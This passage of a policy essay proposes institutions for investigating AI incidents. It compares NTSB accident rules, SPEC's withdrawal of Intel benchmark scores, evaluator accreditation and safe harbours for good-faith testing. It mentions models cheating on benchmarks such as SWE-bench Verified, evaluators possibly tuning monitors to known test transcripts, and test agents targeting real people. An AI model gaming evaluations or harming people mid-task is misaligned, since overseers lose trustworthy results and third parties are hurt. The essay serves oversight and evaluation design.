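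Political control is harder to prevent. The US air-accident board has five members who serve fixed five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, but President Trump still removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in 2025. A levy on developers would at least make it harder for politicians to use the budget as a threat. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* similarly argues that company-funded bodies need control over their own membership and money that the company can't take back.

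### What air-accident investigators give up

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It can take possession of wreckage and issue subpoenas, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes a "probable cause" and makes recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to those addressed to the department.

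49 U.S.C. § 1154 bars the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident, including these conclusions, in damages suits. The Board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports as separate documents that the bar does not cover. Board employees may testify about facts they observed, normally in a deposition, but not about the cause of the accident.

Cockpit recordings have separate protection. The Board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts but not the recording, and a judge can give the parties access to more, under a confidentiality order, if a fair trial requires it. Raw chains of thought could be treated the same way. The investigator would publish the relevant passages, and a court could let the lawyers and experts read the rest.

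The rule makes it easier for companies to help. The Board invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge to join the investigation as "parties", and they would be more guarded if lawyers could present the resulting conclusions to a jury. But victims' lawyers have to hire experts to prove a cause that public investigators may already have established. Claimants and their representatives may not join as parties, while the manufacturer learns the facts early. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study from 2000, warned that parties facing lawsuits have conflicts of interest.

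The bar also limits appeals. A party can ask the Board to reconsider because of new evidence or an error, but in *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015) a federal appeals court refused to review a probable-cause finding that a pilot's father had challenged because it blamed his daughter for a fatal crash. The court held that the report had no legal consequences, partly because nobody could use it in a damages suit. An AI investigator could likewise publish its findings without a trial-like hearing if they bound nobody. If the findings led directly to fines or a recall, the developer would need much stronger rights.

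People may be candid with investigators even without a bar on using investigation reports in court. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the English Court of Appeal let a victim's family use a British air-accident report in a damages claim, and was not persuaded that this would deter people from cooperating. Britain's air-accident investigators have continued their work since.

A similar bar for AI incidents would rarely stop victims from proving that a model cheated, if they could still use the transcripts. It would make it much harder for them to prove why the model cheated, since only an investigator with access to the training data may be able to determine that. A reasonable compromise would keep the investigator's opinions about fault out of court but admit its experiments and measurements.

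### How SPEC withdraws a score

A benchmark's operator can make an official finding without any public power if the finding concerns only the benchmark. For example, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose members include Intel, AMD and other computer companies, publishes tests of processor speed with detailed rules. Companies that submit results must disclose the hardware, software and settings they used, and a committee of members reviews each result before SPEC publishes it.

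SPEC allows companies to tune their compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions, only if the tuning helps a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark. In early 2024, SPEC determined that certain versions of Intel's compiler broke this rule. They applied an optimization based on advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data, which sped up one test that converts XML documents but had little use elsewhere.

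SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant. It left them in its database for historical reference, with a note explaining why, and stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation. It imposed no fine and didn't need to decide whether anyone at Intel had meant to deceive.

This is a good model for a cheating finding about a score because the rule was public beforehand, the notice explained the fault, and readers could still see what had happened. But the problem was found late, after many buyers had already had the chance to rely on the scores. Many of the affected results came from server makers that had used Intel's compiler. Similarly, a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can lose its ranking because the model cheats.

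Rivals on the committee have a reason to find fault with each other, but they also understand the tricks used to cheat. Elon Musk proposed something similar in September when he called for AI companies to test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Outside members with a deciding vote would make such a system fairer. Even then, a benchmark committee would be the wrong body to investigate an attack on another company, because it can only withdraw a score.

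### Standards for evaluators

An official finding needs a method that others accept, whoever has the authority to make it. NIST's AI 800-2, a draft guide published in January 2026, covers how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run the tests and report the results. AEF-1, from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. Neither document gives an evaluator legal authority.

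Standards for individual benchmarks would prevent some disputes. CAISI learned that other evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access only by reading their transcripts. It recommends that a benchmark's documentation specify which tools a model may use and which rules the prompt should contain. Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests building an AI judge into the scoring, so that a prohibited solution fails automatically.

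Accounting bodies are adapting their methods to AI. Desai describes a new scheme that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The scheme could show whether a company regularly reviews transcripts, but a company can pass an examination of its procedures and still misclassify a run.

Evaluators should therefore have to show that they can classify runs correctly. Anti-doping laboratories need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and the World Anti-Doping Agency tests them with samples whose contents it already knows. A licensing authority could likewise send evaluators a mixture of honest, cheating and ambiguous transcripts and publish each evaluator's error rates. It would have to replace the transcripts often, or evaluators could tune their monitors to them.

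### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Official findings would still depend partly on outsiders, who often notice a problem first. Under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, a developer would promise not to sue researchers, provided they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. To avoid unfairly suspending researchers' accounts, the developer could let a trusted third party, such as a university, approve researchers, or it could give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

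Existing US protection is narrower. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but this concerns security flaws and doesn't prevent private lawsuits. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing copyright protections. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from sources other than the ban, such as the platforms' control of accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a template for companies promising to protect AI research, but each company decides whether to adopt it.

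Developers object that anyone caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. To address this, a safe harbour can require researchers to keep records, avoid customers' data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. It should also not cover harm to third parties. AISI's agents targeted real people during a legitimate test, and a developer's promise not to sue would have done nothing for those people.

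A statute could go further than a promise by voiding contract terms that forbid honest publication of test results and by letting courts dismiss weak defamation suits early. Neither step would give researchers access to unreleased models, so incidents inside a company would still need an investigator with the power to enter its premises.
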